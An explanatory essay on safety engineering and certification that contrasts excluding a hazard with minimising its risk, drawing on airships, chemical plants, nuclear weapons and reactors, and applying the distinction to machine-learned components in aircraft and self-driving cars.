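# Excluding a Hazard or Minimising Its Risk: Safety Certification and AI in High-Consequence Systems

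## Hazard, risk, certification and learned components

Safety engineers try to prevent accidents in technical systems such as aircraft, power stations and medical devices. An engineer who finds something dangerous in a design can remove it, or can leave it in and make an accident less likely. The authority that approves the design likewise chooses which of these to require. Manufacturers now want to use parts that get their behaviour from machine learning, and the choice is hard to make for those parts.

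Airships show the difference between excluding a hazard and minimising its risk. An airship floats because its gas weighs less than the air it displaces. The lift is F = gV(ρ_air − ρ_gas), where V is the volume of the gas, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and ρ_air and ρ_gas are the densities of the outside air and the gas. Hydrogen gives the most lift, but it is flammable. Designers prefer helium because it is inert, according to *Controller Design of an Airship* (2025). Using helium excludes the fire hazard of hydrogen. No spark or lightning strike can ignite the lifting gas, so nobody has to estimate how often sparks occur.

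A designer can also keep the hydrogen and work on preventing ignition. *Fire-safe Airship System Design* (2012), for example, proposes a hull made of several balloons, shaped so that natural ventilation stops hydrogen from reaching a dangerous concentration in the central balloon. Such a ship would avoid the cost of helium, which is scarce. But it would still carry hydrogen, and would be protected only while the ventilation worked as calculated.

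Helium also reduces performance. Time's *Aeronautics* put the loss of total lift at some 10%, but the share of fuel capacity lost can be much larger. If a hydrogen ship can lift 100 tonnes and needs 80 for its structure, motors and crew, 20 remain for fuel. With helium, the total falls to 90 tonnes, which leaves 10 for fuel, half as much. Time also pointed out that a helium ship can still catch fire, since its fuel can burn.

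Both approaches appear in the Transport Airship Requirements of March 2000, a German-Dutch code available from the US Federal Aviation Administration. Its one-sentence section on lifting gas requires that the gas "must be non-flammable, non-toxic and non-irritant". For leaking flammable fluids, the designer must instead "minimise the probability of ignition" and limit the damage if ignition occurs. The code also treats helium partly as a risk to be minimised. Helium can displace the oxygen in a cabin, so the ventilation rules limit its concentration where people breathe.

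Hazard exclusion means designing a system so that a given hazard is absent, or cannot arise under stated assumptions. If an airship uses helium to exclude the hazard of its lifting gas catching fire, one assumption is that the supplier delivered helium. Hazard control means leaving the hazard in place and adding measures that make harm less likely or less severe. Risk minimisation commits the designer to neither method, only to whatever gives the lowest expected harm overall. A designer minimising risk could even choose hydrogen, if the smaller fuel load of a helium airship led to enough accidents of other kinds.

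### Harm, risk and the disputed word "hazard"

*Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the standards bodies ISO and IEC for people who draft safety standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Some writers on AI use the word much more broadly. In *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, Habli (2025) includes discrimination, misinformation and threats to democratic institutions, and thinks that safety work should consider them where they are causally relevant. Aircraft certification deals mostly with physical harm.

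Risk combines the severity of a harm with its probability, most simply by multiplying them. The result is an expected value, the average harm per flight or per year over a very long run. The idea goes back to Abraham de Moivre's 1711 paper *De Mensura Sortis*, according to *Definitions and Terminology*, a chapter on the vocabulary of system safety. If a failure would kill 100 people and has a probability of one in a million per flight, the risk is 100 × 0.000001, or 0.0001 expected deaths per flight. A failure that kills one person and happens once in ten thousand flights carries the same risk. A designer who cares only about expected deaths would consider the two failures equally bad.

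Many people see a difference between those two cases, and an engineer need not reduce everything to one number. The definition in *Definitions and Terminology* allows a list in which deaths, property damage and ruined ecosystems are each measured in their own units, with no conversion between them. The same chapter cautions that averages mislead if extreme events are more common than a bell curve would suggest.

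The one-in-a-million probability is itself an estimate and may be wrong. Uncertainty about the probabilities themselves is called epistemic uncertainty. Someone about to roll a fair die knows the odds but not the outcome, whereas if the die may be loaded, they don't know the odds either. If an engineer thinks it equally likely that the 100-death failure has a probability of one in a million or one in ten thousand, the expected deaths rise to about 0.005 per flight. That is fifty times the earlier figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the higher probability is correct. Habli considers epistemic uncertainty particularly significant for AI, where it includes gaps in knowledge about the system, its outputs and its effects on its surroundings.

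"Hazard" is the most troublesome of these terms because specialists define it in conflicting ways. ISO/IEC defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm". The University of York's *Body of Knowledge definitions*, written for work on autonomous systems, describes it as a condition that can develop into an accident through normal events and actions. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reserves the word for circumstances that carry an unacceptable risk of leading to harm. *Definitions and Terminology* defines a hazard as something that substantially raises risk without making an accident certain.

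Under the ISO/IEC definition, hydrogen in the airship's hull is a hazard however good the ventilation, but under Bloomfield and Rushby's, it would no longer be a hazard once ventilation brought the risk down to an acceptable level. Their definition would therefore make no distinction between excluding a hazard and controlling it very well. That may be harmless in their own work, where the task is to find what still needs attention, but it hides the difference between helium and well-ventilated hydrogen.

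Here, a hazard is a condition or property of a system that can lead to harm, however improbable the harm may be. This is close to the ISO/IEC usage, but it is so broad that almost anything qualifies. *Definitions and Terminology* points out that under a similarly broad definition, routine airline flight would itself be a hazard, because a strong enough storm can make an aircraft uncontrollable. The chapter leaves refining the definition to further research. In practice, it helps to name hazards narrowly, because a designer can exclude flammable lifting gas but cannot exclude flight itself.

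It also follows that a system can be safe and still have hazards. ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, where what is tolerable depends on the current values of society. They recommend "protective helmet" over "safety helmet" because readers may take "safety" as a promise that no risk remains. They still rank inherently safe design first among the ways of reducing risk, followed by guards and protective devices, then information for users, because guards can fail and people may ignore instructions. Inherently safe design is broader than hazard exclusion because it includes design changes that only reduce a risk.

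Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar sequence for fire. The engineer first tries to remove the fuel and the sources of ignition, then adds a suppression system if that is impossible or inadequate. The suppression system can itself fail, so the engineer has a new hazard to analyse.

### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers who work on dependable systems use "failure", "fault" and "error" more strictly than people do in everyday speech, and Bloomfield and Rushby set out the definitions. A failure is a departure from what a system should do, whether or not anyone wrote that down. A fault is the cause of a failure, and may be a broken part or a design mistake. An error is an incorrect value or configuration inside the system, which comes after the fault and before the failure.

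In a hypothetical airship, a computer controls the gas pressure. A programmer has entered the wrong conversion factor for a sensor, which is the fault. During a climb the computer calculates a pressure that is too low, which is the error. The valve then stays shut when it should open, which is the failure. If a second sensor exposes the wrong value in time, the computer can correct it and open the valve. This is fault tolerance, because the fault is still in the program but has not led to a failure. Usage varies, and in *Definitions and Terminology* the mistake in the program would itself be an error.

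The University of York definitions separate failures due to random events, mostly physical ones such as wear, from failures due to flaws in specification, design, manufacture, installation or maintenance. Engineers call the first kind random and the second systematic. Statistical models suit random failures well because engineers can measure, for example, the failure rate of a population of valves. A wrong conversion factor has no comparable rate of wearing out, since it is present from the start and causes harm whenever the right circumstances arise.

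Leveson (2003), in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, reproduces an Air Force account of an accident in the early American missile programme. A silo had an elevator for raising the missile to the surface, and the designers had considered only raising a fuelled missile when they chose the counterweights. After an exercise, the crew had to lower the missile with its fuel still aboard. The drive held until the last five feet, then the missile dropped and destroyed the silo. Leveson makes the more general point that serious accidents have happened while every component was working exactly as specified, so counting component failures would miss them.

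### Certification, assurance and testing

Certification is an authority's formal decision that a design meets stated requirements. For an aircraft design, it takes the form of a type certificate. Hybrid Air Vehicles, which is developing an airship-based aircraft, explains in *Another key milestone on Airlander's certification journey* (2022) that the law requires official approval of a design, and that the certificate states that the design meets the airworthiness requirements and should fly safely. The FAA grants the certificate in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) usually does so in the European Union. The manufacturer applies for the certificate and must supply the evidence that the design meets the requirements.

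The regulator and the applicant need to settle the requirements before anyone can judge the evidence, and for unusual aircraft that takes some negotiation. The American airworthiness standards had no separate part for airships, so the FAA's *AC 21.17-1A* (1992) listed design criteria that the agency would accept for conventional non-rigid airships, while leaving room for others. A Federal Register notice (2004) records that, for certain large airships, the agency had instead proposed the German-Dutch code, which bans flammable lifting gas.

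EASA faced a similar gap when it received applications for large airships. According to the comments and replies on its *Proposed Special Condition SC GAS Issue 01*, the agency worked with an industry group to draft broad requirements with two designs in mind, a rigid cargo airship of 260,000 cubic metres and a smaller hybrid for up to 55 passengers. It planned to work out with each applicant the detailed means of showing compliance, which could include the older codes if the certification team agreed.

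A certificate records a judgement that a system meets certain criteria, and either the criteria or the judgement may be poor. Leveson repeats a story about the DC-10 airliner, whose baggage door had failed in accidents at Windsor, Ontario, and later at Paris. An interviewer asked the head of the FAA how he could still consider the door safe. "Of course it is safe, we certified it," he replied, apparently in earnest.

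A certificate should rest on assurance, which Bloomfield and Rushby describe as the process of justifying claims that a system will not do certain harmful things, or will do them only very rarely, so that it is rational to believe those claims. Engineers may present the result as an assurance case, a structured argument that leads from evidence to a main claim. For the helium airship, a small part of the case might use measurements of the gas supply to argue that the gas in the hull cannot burn. A manufacturer can do this work without involving any authority. An authority can also issue a certificate based on a bad argument.

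The University of York defines testing as "Evaluation through operation", which means running the system and seeing what it does. Tests supply some of the evidence in an assurance case, and analysis of the design supplies more. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that testing is not enough on its own when very high confidence is needed, and that engineers must then also understand how the system works internally.

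### Learned components

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. One example is a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image. Its developers start with a very large formula containing perhaps millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. They run it on example images for which they already have the right answers, measure the error in its outputs, and adjust the weights to reduce the average error. They repeat this many times without anyone writing down what a runway looks like. Bloomfield and Rushby describe such behaviour as "developed experimentally" and regard the component's inner workings as opaque.

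After training, developers freeze the weights of most networks. The network is then a huge but ordinary calculation that gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. Some systems, however, keep learning in service, and small rounding differences between computers can change a result. Chatbots usually choose each word partly at random, but this is a separate step after the network's calculation, and developers can switch it off. A learned component doesn't require any of these sources of variation, and an engineer building one for an aircraft can avoid most of them.

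The word "probabilistic", which people often apply to machine learning, mainly describes the evidence about a network once it is frozen. Suppose the developers test the runway finder on 10,000 new images and it gets 20 wrong. The 0.2% error rate they report describes that collection of images, and it applies to real flights only if the images there resemble those in the test. The network may also give its answer a score of 0.97, which looks like a probability. But the same image always gets the same score, and answers with that score need not be right 97% of the time.

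Habli gives the example of a system that misclassifies a "slow down" traffic sign in fog. If the network is frozen, this is much closer to a systematic failure than to a random one, because the network will make the same mistake if it receives the same image again, and so will a second copy installed as a backup. Whether the camera encounters that sign in fog does vary, so the network's failure rate depends partly on the roads or skies where people use it.

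A manufacturer with a hydrogen airship cannot satisfy the airship code's rule on lifting gas by calculating that a fire is a one-in-a-billion event, because the rule sets no probability to meet. The code's section on leaking fuel, by contrast, is about measures that make ignition improbable. A learned component comes with error rates, which are evidence of how often it goes wrong, but there is usually no change as simple as replacing the gas that would stop it from going wrong dangerously. Should a certifier ask how small the risk is, or whether the hazard has been ruled out?

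## What it means to exclude a hazard

An engineer who claims to have excluded a hazard should be able to name the hazard, say which system the claim covers and for how long, and list the assumptions behind it. For the helium airship, the claim would be that the lifting gas cannot burn at any time while it is in the hull, assuming it really is helium.

One way to tell exclusion from control is to imagine that the triggering event is certain. If lightning strikes a helium airship on every flight, the helium still does not burn. On a hydrogen airship with lightning protection, every strike is another chance for the protection to fail, so twice as many strikes mean roughly twice the risk. Hazard control therefore depends on how often triggering events occur and how often the protection fails, while exclusion depends on assumptions that are either true or false. An engineer can be unsure about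 those assumptions too, but a check such as testing the gas will often settle the matter.

### Four families of safety principles

Excluding hazards is only one way engineers make systems safer. *Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) lists 24 principles from the engineering literature and sorts them into four families: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards.

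Excluding a hazard is a form of inherently safe design. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) describes inherently safe design as "the exclusion of a potential hazard from the system", and its example is also an airship without hydrogen. A safety reserve is strength beyond the expected need. In an example from *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006), a bridge with a safety factor of 2 should by calculation carry twice the heaviest load it will meet in practice. The extra strength also gives some protection against mistakes in the calculation.

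A system has the safe-fail property if it remains harmless when it fails. The dead man's handle on a train is an old example. If the driver falls asleep and lets go of it, the train stops. Procedural safeguards are measures outside the core design, such as operator training.

The boundaries between the families are partly a matter of convenience. Two years earlier, Hansson had listed multiple independent barriers as a separate principle and left training and maintenance outside the main four. A reserve or a fail-safe device can sometimes support a claim of exclusion, but a procedure alone cannot, because people forget or skip procedures.

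### Kletz and the hierarchy of controls

The chemical engineer Trevor Kletz did the most to turn avoiding hazards into a design method. In 1974 a leak at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, led to an explosion that killed 28 people. The plant processed cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, and held a large amount of it hot and under pressure. Kletz explains in *Inherently Safer Plants* that it held so much because the process was inefficient. Only a small part of the liquid reacted on each pass, and the rest had to go round again. If a tenth of the liquid reacts each time, ten tonnes must flow through the reactors for every tonne that reacts.

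Kletz, then a safety adviser at the chemical company ICI, contributed to a government enquiry into the wider implications of the disaster. According to Flavell-While's *Trevor Kletz*, he argued that the best way to make the plant safer was to convert more of the liquid on each pass and so keep less of it on site. He set out the general idea in a 1978 article, "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". He described it as "the avoidance of hazards rather than their control by added-on protective equipment", according to The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On*.

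He came to recommend four methods: use less of the dangerous material (intensification), use a safer one (substitution), use it in a less dangerous form or under milder conditions (attenuation), or change the design so that a failure does less damage (limitation of effects). Most of these reduce a hazard without excluding it. Intensification excludes a hazard only if so little material remains that nobody would be harmed if all of it escaped.

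Substituting one material for another can exclude a hazard entirely. One of Kletz's examples is the purification of helium, which can involve passing the gas over a bed of very cold carbon. If the helium contains too much oxygen, the carbon soaks it up and the mixture can explode. Silica gel purifies the helium less efficiently, but it cannot burn, so it cannot cause this kind of explosion.

Kletz also distinguished inherent safety from passive safety, two ideas that people easily confuse. A water spray is an active measure because someone or something must turn it on. Fire insulation is passive because it works without being turned on, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and forget to put it back. An inherently safe structure cannot burn, so it doesn't depend on insulation staying in place.

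Workplace safety agencies teach a similar ranking, the hierarchy of hazard controls. Its five levels, from most to least preferred, are elimination, substitution, engineering controls, administrative controls and personal protective equipment. For example, an employer can eliminate the danger of falling from a height by moving the work to ground level. If that isn't possible, guard rails are an engineering control, rules about who may climb are an administrative control, and a harness is personal protective equipment. The lower levels depend more on people doing the right thing every time. Elimination is often impossible, as it is for a crew whose job is to remove asbestos.

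Hendershot's *Inherently Safer Design* (2004) applies the chemical industry's version to a lawn mower. A string trimmer has no spinning blade, which makes it inherently safer. The deck over a mower's blade is passive protection, a switch that stops the blade when the user lets go is active, and steel-toed shoes are procedural. Hendershot considers this order usually, but not always, to run from most to least reliable, and expects most real systems to need several of these measures together.

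### Three strengths of exclusion

Engineers' grounds for claiming to have excluded a hazard vary widely in strength. The strongest is that the dangerous material or condition is physically absent, so nothing has to work to keep it away. Using helium instead of hydrogen is one example. Another, also from Kletz, is a waterworks that adjusts the acidity of drinking water with carbon dioxide instead of sulphuric acid. An operator can add too much sulphuric acid, but excess carbon dioxide does not dissolve, so the limit does not depend on maintaining a valve or alarm.

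A weaker ground for exclusion is that the dangerous state is conceivable, but a mechanism or a proof rules it out under stated assumptions. Hendershot describes a chemical reaction that could run out of control and produce a pressure of 120 pounds per square inch, inside a vessel that can withstand 200. The pressure can still occur, but the design excludes a burst vessel, provided that 120 is the worst case and the vessel keeps enough of its strength. The safety factor is 200/120, or about 1.7, so corrosion would have to remove 40% of the vessel's strength before the claim failed.

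A mathematical proof can exclude a hazard in software if its assumptions hold. Suppose an engineer proves that the airship computer's program opens the gas valve whenever the calculated pressure exceeds a limit. The proof covers every possible input, which no set of tests could do. But the wrong conversion factor makes the calculated pressure too low, so the valve stays shut while the real pressure climbs. The proof is correct, but it depends on the calculated pressure matching the real one.

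Blocking is hard to distinguish from very good control. An engineer could call any protective device an "exclusion" by assuming that it works. To prevent this, the assumptions should be facts that someone can check independently of the conclusion, such as the thickness of the vessel wall or the largest amount of chemical that fits inside. If the engineer can give only the fraction of occasions on which a device works, the device is a control.

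The weakest ground for excluding an event is that the designers judge it too unlikely to plan for. Nothing prevents the event, so they exclude it only from their plans. The *Titanic* could float with four of its sixteen compartments flooded. People believed it unsinkable, and it carried lifeboats for only about half of those aboard.

Hansson imagines a modern version, in which a shipbuilder has a convincing analysis showing that a new ship will almost certainly never sink. Lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion per life saved, so a cost-benefit analyst recommends leaving them out. Hansson thinks a good engineer should refuse, because the calculation may be wrong. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the lifeboats cost $10 million and would save 1,000 people if the ship sank, and the analysis puts the chance of sinking at one in 100,000. The lifeboats then save 0.01 lives on average,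 at $1 billion per life. If there is also a 1% chance that the analysts overlooked a flaw that gives the ship a one-in-ten chance of sinking, the average rises to about one life, and the cost per life saved falls to about $10 million.

Careful organisations do make such errors. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, had analysed the risks of the liquid helium that cools the magnets of its Large Hadron Collider and defined a "maximum credible incident", the worst its analysts found believable. In September 2008 an electrical fault released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, reports that the flow substantially exceeded that maximum. CERN then reassessed the scenario and changed its protection measures.

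### Hard cases

A fire suppression system can create a hazard even when it works as intended. Some systems flood a room with carbon dioxide, which puts out the fire by displacing oxygen and can suffocate anyone inside.

Hendershot warns that any change to a system, even one meant to improve safety, can create hazards, and gives car airbags as an example. Early airbags sometimes seriously injured or killed small people in collisions that would otherwise have done them little harm. One response was to let people disarm the airbag, which excluded the new hazard completely but left them with less protection in a serious crash. Later designs inflated less violently, which reduced the new hazard and kept the protection.

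A substitute material can also introduce a different hazard from the one it removes. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which is toxic and flammable, or other fluids that were flammable or corrosive. Chlorofluorocarbons replaced them in the 1930s and removed these dangers, but decades later scientists discovered that these chemicals damaged the environment. The change did exclude fire and poisoning, but a design is inherently safer only with respect to a particular hazard. Some home refrigerators now contain as little as 120 grams of isobutane, a flammable gas, so their designers have knowingly brought back a small fire hazard.

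An excluded hazard can also return when a design change removes whatever was excluding it. Kletz mentions a plant that copied an older one except that the floors were ten feet apart instead of eight. The extra distance stopped a flow that depended on natural convection. The plant lost only efficiency, but some nuclear reactors rely on natural convection for cooling after a shutdown.

American nuclear weapons are a graver example. Weaver, in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, recounts that crews originally kept the nuclear material separate from the weapon until shortly before intended use. Several bombers carrying weapons crashed in the early 1950s, but a nuclear detonation was not possible because an essential part was missing. In the late 1950s designers moved to weapons with the material already inside. These were quicker to use and safer for handlers, but an accidental nuclear detonation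 was no longer physically impossible. Anyone who changes a design therefore needs to know which hazards the old design excluded.

### Assured safety for nuclear weapons

After that change, safety depended on components meant to prevent an accidental detonation. Donnell (2011) acknowledges in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* that engineers at first relied on assumptions with no technical basis about how these parts would behave in a crash or fire. In January 1961 a bomber carrying two nuclear weapons broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. Weaver cites a later memo in which an engineer at Sandia, the laboratory where Weaver and Donnell worked, found that the accident had defeated three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb.

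In 1968 the US Department of Defense set limits on the probability that a nuclear weapon would detonate by accident. The limit is one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal storage and handling, and one in a million in an accident such as a crash or fire. The second limit assumes that the accident has already happened, so designers cannot meet it by showing that crashes are rare.

Sandia's safety engineers concluded that they could not demonstrate such figures from accident records or tests. Donnell counts 32 accidents in the history of the American arsenal, none of which caused a nuclear detonation. Even if the chance of detonation had been one in a hundred per accident, there would have been about a 72% chance of seeing none in 32 accidents. Tests destroy the hardware and are very expensive, and suitable facilities do not exist for some of the conditions. Accidents also vary so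 much that Donnell thinks no number of destructive tests would be adequate.

The engineers began studying how components behave under extreme conditions. Some of their most basic assumptions proved false, and they filled a "burned board room" with damaged parts to convince managers and visiting officials. Within two years they had developed a new approach, which Sandia calls assured safety. Donnell defines it as a design that is safe in any accident, including those its designers never considered.

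That sounds impossible to demonstrate, and the argument for it depends on what counts as predictable. Donnell calls behaviour predictable if knowledge and experience show that it is certain to happen. The knowledge must concern properties that engineers can identify, analyse, test, control and verify, and it should be based on fundamental physics and chemistry. An engineer who knows how a material responds to extreme conditions doesn't need to know which accident will produce them. Sandia still runs tests, but to check this understanding and the computer models based on it. A long run of successful tests would not be enough by itself.

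A weapon has to work when the proper authority orders its use, so the hazard cannot be physically absent. Assured safety is therefore a form of blocking. The one-in-a-million figure also remains. Weaver explains that engineers reach it by combining two protections, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. Both will fail one time in a million, but only if their failures are independent, which Weaver says is harder to achieve as a system grows more complex.

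Sandia's claims are hard to check because outsiders cannot examine the designs in detail. Weaver reports, though, that participants in a 2012 workshop held by two American scientific organisations were generally not very worried about the safety of existing warheads. Donnell acknowledges that some aspects of the designs can never be as perfect as "assured safety" implies, and Weaver recalls that most weapon engineers of the 1950s and 1960s also believed their designs were safe.

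### Practical elimination in nuclear power

Civil nuclear regulators want designers to "practically eliminate" the worst accidents, which means making them either physically impossible or extremely improbable. The term first appeared in 1993, in safety objectives for future pressurised water reactors, according to the reference article *Practical Elimination*.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies the concept of practical elimination to accidents that could cause an early or a large release of radioactive material. A release is early if people outside the plant would need protective measures, such as evacuation, that are unlikely to be fully effective in time. It is large if protective measures limited in time and area would not be enough. The IAEA sets no numerical thresholds for either, although some countries have set their own.

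The IAEA's 2024 safety guide SSG-88 gives designers two ways to show practical elimination. They can demonstrate that a sequence of events is physically impossible. If they cannot, they must show that it is, "with a high level of confidence, extremely unlikely to arise". The IAEA prefers the first way but expects it to be available only in very specific cases. To count as physically impossible, a sequence must be ruled out by the laws of nature, and the argument may not rely on operators or on active components, which are parts that have to act to do their job.

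The guide's examples include a reactor core in which the nuclear reaction weakens by itself whenever the power starts to rise. Another example concerns boron, which absorbs neutrons and so restrains the reaction. A sudden inflow of water with too little boron could make the power surge. The IAEA accepts a demonstration that only a harmless volume of this water could ever enter the core. This is closer to blocking than to absence, because it holds only while the plant keeps the layout that limits the volume.

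The same hazard can require different kinds of argument in different reactors. If a core melts while the system is at high pressure, molten fuel may spray into the containment, the strong building around the reactor, and overheat it. In a pressurised heavy water reactor, the tubes that hold the fuel would burst and release the pressure before much of the core had melted, so the IAEA treats the high-pressure spray as physically impossible there. A reactor with a single large pressure vessel would not release the pressure this way, so its designers have to add a system that does. Operators may have to start that system, and the designers must argue that failure is extremely unlikely.

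The IAEA wants that argument to rest mainly on engineering judgement and deterministic analysis, with probabilities as support, so a small calculated probability is not enough by itself. In deterministic analysis, engineers assume that a particular failure happens and work out the consequences, regardless of how often it would occur. A plant that meets its numerical target may still need further protection if more is reasonably practicable. Designers who use a target must also add up all the sequences. If the target for large releases is one in a million per year, twenty separate sequences at one in ten million each would total two in a million, twice the target.

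The sudden rupture of a reactor's main pressure vessel is an example of a hazard that must be excluded with high confidence. Designers do not equip plants to cope with it, so the whole case depends on preventing it. They have to choose suitable steel, keep the vessel as free of defects as possible, make sure it can tolerate those that remain, and understand how defects grow. The operator then has to monitor for leaks and inspect the vessel throughout its life. Engineers may also calculate the probability of fracture, but this supplements the other evidence. They exclude the rupture because it is improbable, which is the weakest ground for exclusion, but their case is much stronger than the case for believing that the *Titanic* could not sink.

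"Practically eliminated" can therefore describe an accident that is physically impossible or one that is very hard to bring about, and a reader has to check the supporting argument to find out which. Even when designers have practically eliminated large releases in either sense, the IAEA still requires the authorities to prepare for an emergency as the last line of defence.

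## Arguments for excluding a hazard and the objections to them

A designer who excludes a hazard rules out some designs before comparing them, and one of those might have caused the least harm overall. Defenders of exclusion have to explain why that is worth accepting.

The two aims are easier to compare in symbols. For a design d, let λ₁(d), λ₂(d) and so on be the hourly rates of the different accidents it can have, and let L₁, L₂ and so on be the losses they cause. The expected loss per hour is

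R(d) = λ₁(d)L₁ + λ₂(d)L₂ + …

A risk minimiser chooses the design with the smallest R(d) from all available designs. A designer who excludes a hazard starts by discarding every design that could reach the hazardous state under the stated assumptions, then chooses the remaining design with the smallest R(d). In a weaker version, the designer discards only designs where the worst accident's rate exceeds a limit, such as one per billion hours.

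Excluding a hazard rules out some options, and the lowest risk among those that remain cannot be lower than the lowest risk among them all. So if the estimated rates are correct and R(d) includes everything that matters, excluding a hazard can never do better than minimising risk, and it may do worse. Anyone arguing for exclusion has to dispute one of those two conditions or doubt that companies and regulators could carry out the minimisation properly.

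Suppose design A causes a loss of 1 about once every 1,000 hours, and design B causes a loss of 100,000 at an estimated rate of once in a billion hours. A's expected loss is 0.001 per hour. B's depends on how good the estimate is:

| True rate of B's accident | Expected loss of B per hour | Expected loss of A per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion hours (the estimate) | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 100 million hours | 0.001 | 0.001 |
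| 1 in 10 million hours | 0.01 | 0.001 |

B is ten times better than A if the estimate is right, but ten times worse if the estimate is a hundred times too low. A designer who rejects any design that could cause the large loss chooses A. A designer who only sets a limit of one in a billion hours would accept B based on the estimate, then choose it over A. This weaker version of exclusion therefore relies on the same estimate as risk minimisation, unless the designer also demands independent grounds for believing it.

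### Small probabilities are poorly known

The philosopher Hansson argues from cases where the probabilities are unknown. Engineers cannot assign a meaningful probability to a kind of failure nobody has foreseen, or to how people will react to a new design. Drivers of cars with better brakes, for example, have driven faster or braked later.

Applied to the choice between A and B, the argument runs as follows:

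1. Catastrophic failures of a new system are too rare to count, so engineers have to calculate their rate from a model.
2. The model may be wrong, and nobody can reliably adjust a calculation for the possibility that the calculation itself is mistaken.
3. When the loss is very large, an error in the rate can change which design is best.
4. If the catastrophe cannot happen, the choice does not depend on its rate.

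Errors of the necessary size can arise even when engineers have good data. Hansson points out that test results for a material often fit two probability curves about equally well, even though the curves differ at the extremes. Suppose that the cables holding up an airship's cabin have an average strength of 100 units and a standard deviation of 10. On a bell curve, 15.9% of cables are weaker than 90 units. On a lognormal curve, which is slightly lopsided, the figure is 15.7%. Engineers probably could not tell from a few dozen tests which curve was right. But the share of cables weaker than 60 units is about 3 in 100,000 on the bell curve, roughly 160 times the lognormal figure of 2 in 10 million.

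A risk minimiser can reply that doubts about an estimate belong in the calculation. If there is a 10% chance that B's true rate is the worse one, its mean expected loss is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.00109 per hour. That is slightly more than A's 0.001, so the minimiser also picks A, without a special rule about catastrophes.

This reply is correct in principle, but its result is sensitive to small changes in the weight given to the worse rate. A has the lower expected loss only if that weight exceeds one in eleven, or about 9%. At 5%, B's mean loss is only about 0.0006, and B is clearly better. It is hard to imagine evidence that would let an analyst defend 10% against a colleague who preferred 5%, and an analyst who works for B's manufacturer has a reason to prefer 5%. The minimiser can fairly answer that anyone who picks A on these grounds is acting as if the weight were above 9% and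 might as well say so. For rare and severe losses, then, expected-loss reasoning still gives an answer, but that answer depends mostly on a guessed weight.

Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues (2024) summarise a seminar of safety engineers and machine learning researchers in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*. They advise anyone deciding whether to deploy a self-driving car to consider both its expected safety and how uncertain that estimate is. If the range of possible safety levels includes unacceptable ones, the developer may first need to collect more data, which can sometimes narrow the range.

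Hansson's argument supports exclusion, but he also uses it to defend safety factors and multiple barriers. Sweden, for example, plans to put its nuclear waste in copper canisters, surround them with clay and bury them in deep rock. By the usual standards of probabilistic analysis, not all of these barriers would be necessary, but the copper may fail for a reason the analysts left out. The barriers control the hazard without excluding it, because the waste remains dangerous throughout. Someone could therefore accept everything Hansson says about uncertainty and still prefer extra protection of this kind to excluding the hazard.

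### What an average leaves out

Expected loss puts all harms and costs on one scale and adds them up. If one unit of loss is worth $10,000, B's accident costs $1 billion and, at the estimated rate, adds $1 per hour to the expected loss. If a new feature created a second risk of the same size but saved $2 of fuel per hour, a risk minimiser would install it. Many people would object to saving $2 an hour by adding a way for the system to kill a large number of people, especially if those who saved the money were not the ones in danger.

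Yet people often trade risk for convenience. Anyone who drives across town for a better meal accepts a small chance of killing someone, and a rule against all such trades would forbid the trip. A minimiser who is especially averse to catastrophes can also give them more weight than the sum of their individual losses. If the designer multiplies B's loss by ten, A and B rank equally at the estimated rate.

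But any finite multiplier still leaves some saving that would justify the extra risk. With an infinite one, the designer cannot choose between two designs that both have some tiny chance of disaster. A limit on the rate avoids both problems, since it forbids such trades above a certain level and allows them below it. Someone still has to choose the level, which takes much the same judgement as choosing a multiplier.

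Comparing average losses also assumes a long run. Suppose the company operating the system has reserves of 10,000 units. Over a million hours, A would cause about 1,000 losses of one unit each, which the company could pay for, investigate and probably use to improve the design. B would most likely cause no loss in that time, but a single accident would bankrupt the company. After 10,000 hours, A would have caused about ten losses, enough for a rough check on its estimated rate. B would almost certainly have caused none, which would not show whether its estimate was right.

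Bloomfield and Rushby make a similar distinction. They consider recovering from failures a reasonable strategy for new technologies when some failures are acceptable and people can learn from them. They do not think this strategy applies directly to systems whose failure would be irreversible or have very serious consequences for society, although its methods could help detect near misses before a critical stage.

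The argument from irreversibility is strongest for losses that destroy the ability to recover, such as the loss of a whole city. It is weaker for ordinary fatal accidents, because each death is irreversible whether or not anyone else dies in the same accident. If the losses in the example were deaths, A would kill about 1,000 people in a million hours, while B would kill 100 on average if its estimate were right. Refusing a safer technology can therefore cause irreversible losses too.

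### Limits are easier to enforce

Manufacturers and regulators often disagree about estimates, and the manufacturer usually knows more. A regulator can confirm that a design respects a limit by examining only that design. For example, an inspector can test the gas in an airship without knowing what a hydrogen version would have cost. To confirm that the manufacturer had minimised risk, the regulator would have to compare the design with every alternative and settle the value of every harm and cost.

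The safety engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen make this case for self-driving cars in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). They think developers usually lack the resources to analyse every hazard that could arise between a car and the rest of a city, and that constraining how the car may behave is more practical. One possible rule is that the car must pull out of the traffic lanes when a fire engine with its siren and lights on is nearby, whatever the car's software calculates about the collision risk. Anyone with a video of the street could check whether the car obeyed.

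Only limits on things people can observe have this advantage. A limit of one accident in a billion hours is as hard to check as any other very small probability. Simple rules also have drawbacks. They can forbid the safest action in an unusual situation, and a company that has met a limit has no reason to improve further. Koopman and Widen themselves warn that companies concerned mainly with compliance will interpret a standard in whatever way is cheapest.

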